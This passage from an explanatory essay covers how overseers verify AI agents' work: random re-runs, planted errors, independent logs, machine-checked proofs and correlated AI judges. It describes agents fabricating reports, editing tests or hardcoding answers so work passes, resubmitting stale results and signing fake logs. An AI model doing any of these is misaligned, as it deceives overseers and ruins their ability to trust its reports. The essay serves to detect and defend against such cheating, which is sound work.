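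Vaid's findings make it important to sample reports from many teams. Imagine 100 teams of ten agents, where each agent writes one report and five teams fabricate all of theirs. An overseer who re-runs one report from each of 60 teams has about a 99% chance of catching a fabrication. If she re-runs all ten reports from six teams instead, the chance is about 27%, because she will probably miss all five bad teams. A clean sample from last month is also weak evidence about this month if a cheat has since begun to spread.

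### Planting known errors

Organisations can re-run work to test the agents and plant known errors to test the reviewers. To test a reviewer, an organisation slips reports with known faults and reports it has verified into the reviewer's normal work. It removes the faulty ones before anyone can act on them. The shares of faulty and verified reports that the reviewer rejects give the reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell the two apart) and criterion (how readily they reject reports in general).

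In this invented example, a reviewer catches fewer planted faults than before. A positive criterion means a lean towards accepting.

| | Faulty reports rejected | Verified reports rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Later, if the reviewer only became more lenient | 40% | 3.7% | 1.53 | +1.02 |
| Later, if the reviewer became worse at telling them apart | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | +0.77 |

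The lenient reviewer may only need to learn how common faults are, while the other may need more time or fewer reports. This method could also have resolved the main uncertainty in Yu and colleagues' study. If the planted faults stay equally hard to spot, better code from the agents cannot explain why a reviewer catches fewer of them.

The method needs a fair number of planted reports. With 40 faulty ones, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

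Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones a reviewer has missed. If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and finds six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, and the reviewer missed four. That estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, as may happen when agents make subtler errors than the ones people plant.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applies a similar idea to agents by building shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can tell whether an agent has used one. This measures cheating without relying on people or AI judges, both of which Efroni considers potentially unreliable.

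### Records that the agent does not write

Some evidence comes from sources the agent cannot alter. If an agent reports a four-hour experiment, the computing provider's bill should show about four hours of use. A bank's record of a payment is better evidence than an agent's statement that it paid. Jarmak proposes a similar rule for coding agents, under which an agent's own report can show that an attempt is ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can establish that the work is complete.

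A record is independent only if the agent lacks permission to change it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents in a setting where they could edit the files used to test their work or write programs that just contained the expected answers. In such a setting, the agent may have faked a passing result.

The overseer should also confirm that the check ran on the version of the work she is about to accept. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the exact version of the work, the version of the checking software and the environment in which the check ran. Otherwise an agent could pass a test, change the program and submit the earlier result.

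Logs are more useful when software separate from the AI system writes them. That software can record each action as it happens, attach a hash of the previous entry and sign the new one. If somebody later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. As with Content Credentials on a photo, a valid signature does not show that the record is complete or true. For example, an agent that holds the signing key can sign a fabricated log.

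### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows an unusually strong check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Persuasive writing can't get an invalid proof accepted. Ding and colleagues rank such checks above software tests and physical measurements, and put AI models' opinions in the lowest group.

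A person must still confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. For example, Lean would accept a valid proof of the useless theorem that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because no such number exists. A similar problem can be much harder to see in a long theorem with dozens of definitions.

When software checks a proof, readers still need to know exactly which statement was proved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force. Someone who heard only that Lean had checked a solution could be certain, wrongly, that this version had been solved.

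The same case shows that checking a result can take much less work than producing it. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, which an outside estimate said would cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars. Few overseers could afford to repeat that search. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, and anyone who has the finished file can check it again.

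People can't check most work with a formal proof, because nobody can write a theorem stating that a market report is fair or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

### Why nine AI judges may be worth only two

Organisations that can't find enough human reviewers may ask several AI models to judge each report. That helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* judges give scores with equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging the scores reduces the error less than it would if the judges were independent, so the panel is worth only

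n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. If nine AI judges are worth two independent votes, then 9 ÷ (1 + 8ρ) = 2, and the average correlation is about 0.44.

| Average correlation of errors | What nine judges are worth | The most that any number of judges could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.30 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.66 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest correlations that Tan and colleagues found between AI models judging evidence photos. The correlation between people and models was only about 0.3, which would make one person and one model worth about 1.5 independent judges, slightly more than nine models with a correlation of 0.66. These figures measure only how independent the judges are, so adding a careless person could still make the verdicts worse. The formula is an approximation for yes-or-no votes.

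Gabor and colleagues found that a single AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear-cut cheating, and that testing the work on hidden examples as well added very little. This is more encouraging than Efroni's view of AI judges, but both could be right if judges do well in obvious cases and poorly in ambiguous ones. An overseer could let a single model flag the obvious cases and spend the money this saves on re-runs or a person's time.

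### How much checking is worthwhile

Checking output already takes a large share of the time people spend working with AI. According to Felder and colleagues, *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, found that checking took 22.4% of programmers' session time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 survey of scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

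Another check is worthwhile if it prevents an average loss greater than its cost. Suppose that accepting a fabricated report costs a company $2,000, and that a $40 re-run catches 95% of fabrications. If 5% of reports are fabricated, each re-run prevents an average loss of $95, so the company should re-run them all. If 0.8% are fabricated, the average is about $15, and the company should re-run only a sample, mainly to find out whether the rate has risen. Re-running every report breaks even when about 2.1% are fabricated.

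If most of the work is good, distrusting all of it would be worse than either policy. If 0.8% of reports are fabricated, an overseer who rejected 1,000 reports would avoid eight fabrications but also reject 992 authentic reports. If both errors were equally bad, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 124 in favor of fabrication to reject a report.

A more serious objection is that most research on overseers is older than the agents people now supervise. *Reading Between the Lines* dates from 2022, Kim and Vaughan's team prepared Theta's answers in mid-2024, and the code reviews in Yu and colleagues' study end in July 2025. Agents now hand over far more work at once, which probably makes careful reading harder, though some agents seem to cheat rarely. Felder and colleagues used models from 2026 but chose tasks that developers could review in one sitting.

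A better experiment would give overseers reports on day-long agent runs, including some known fabrications. It would randomly vary whether each report came with an explanation, records that the agent could not alter, or both. The researchers would count how many authentic and fabricated reports the overseers accepted.

AI agents can already produce research faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of agents do research in several scientific fields, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the results they had checked.

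Random re-runs have the advantage that the number needed depends on the share of reports that are fabricated and hardly at all on the total number of reports. If 5% are fabricated, 60 re-runs are about as likely to expose a problem among 100,000 reports as among 1,000. But they show only that there is a problem. Among the 100,000 reports, they would expose about three of the 5,000 fabricated ones, and the overseer would still have to find the rest.
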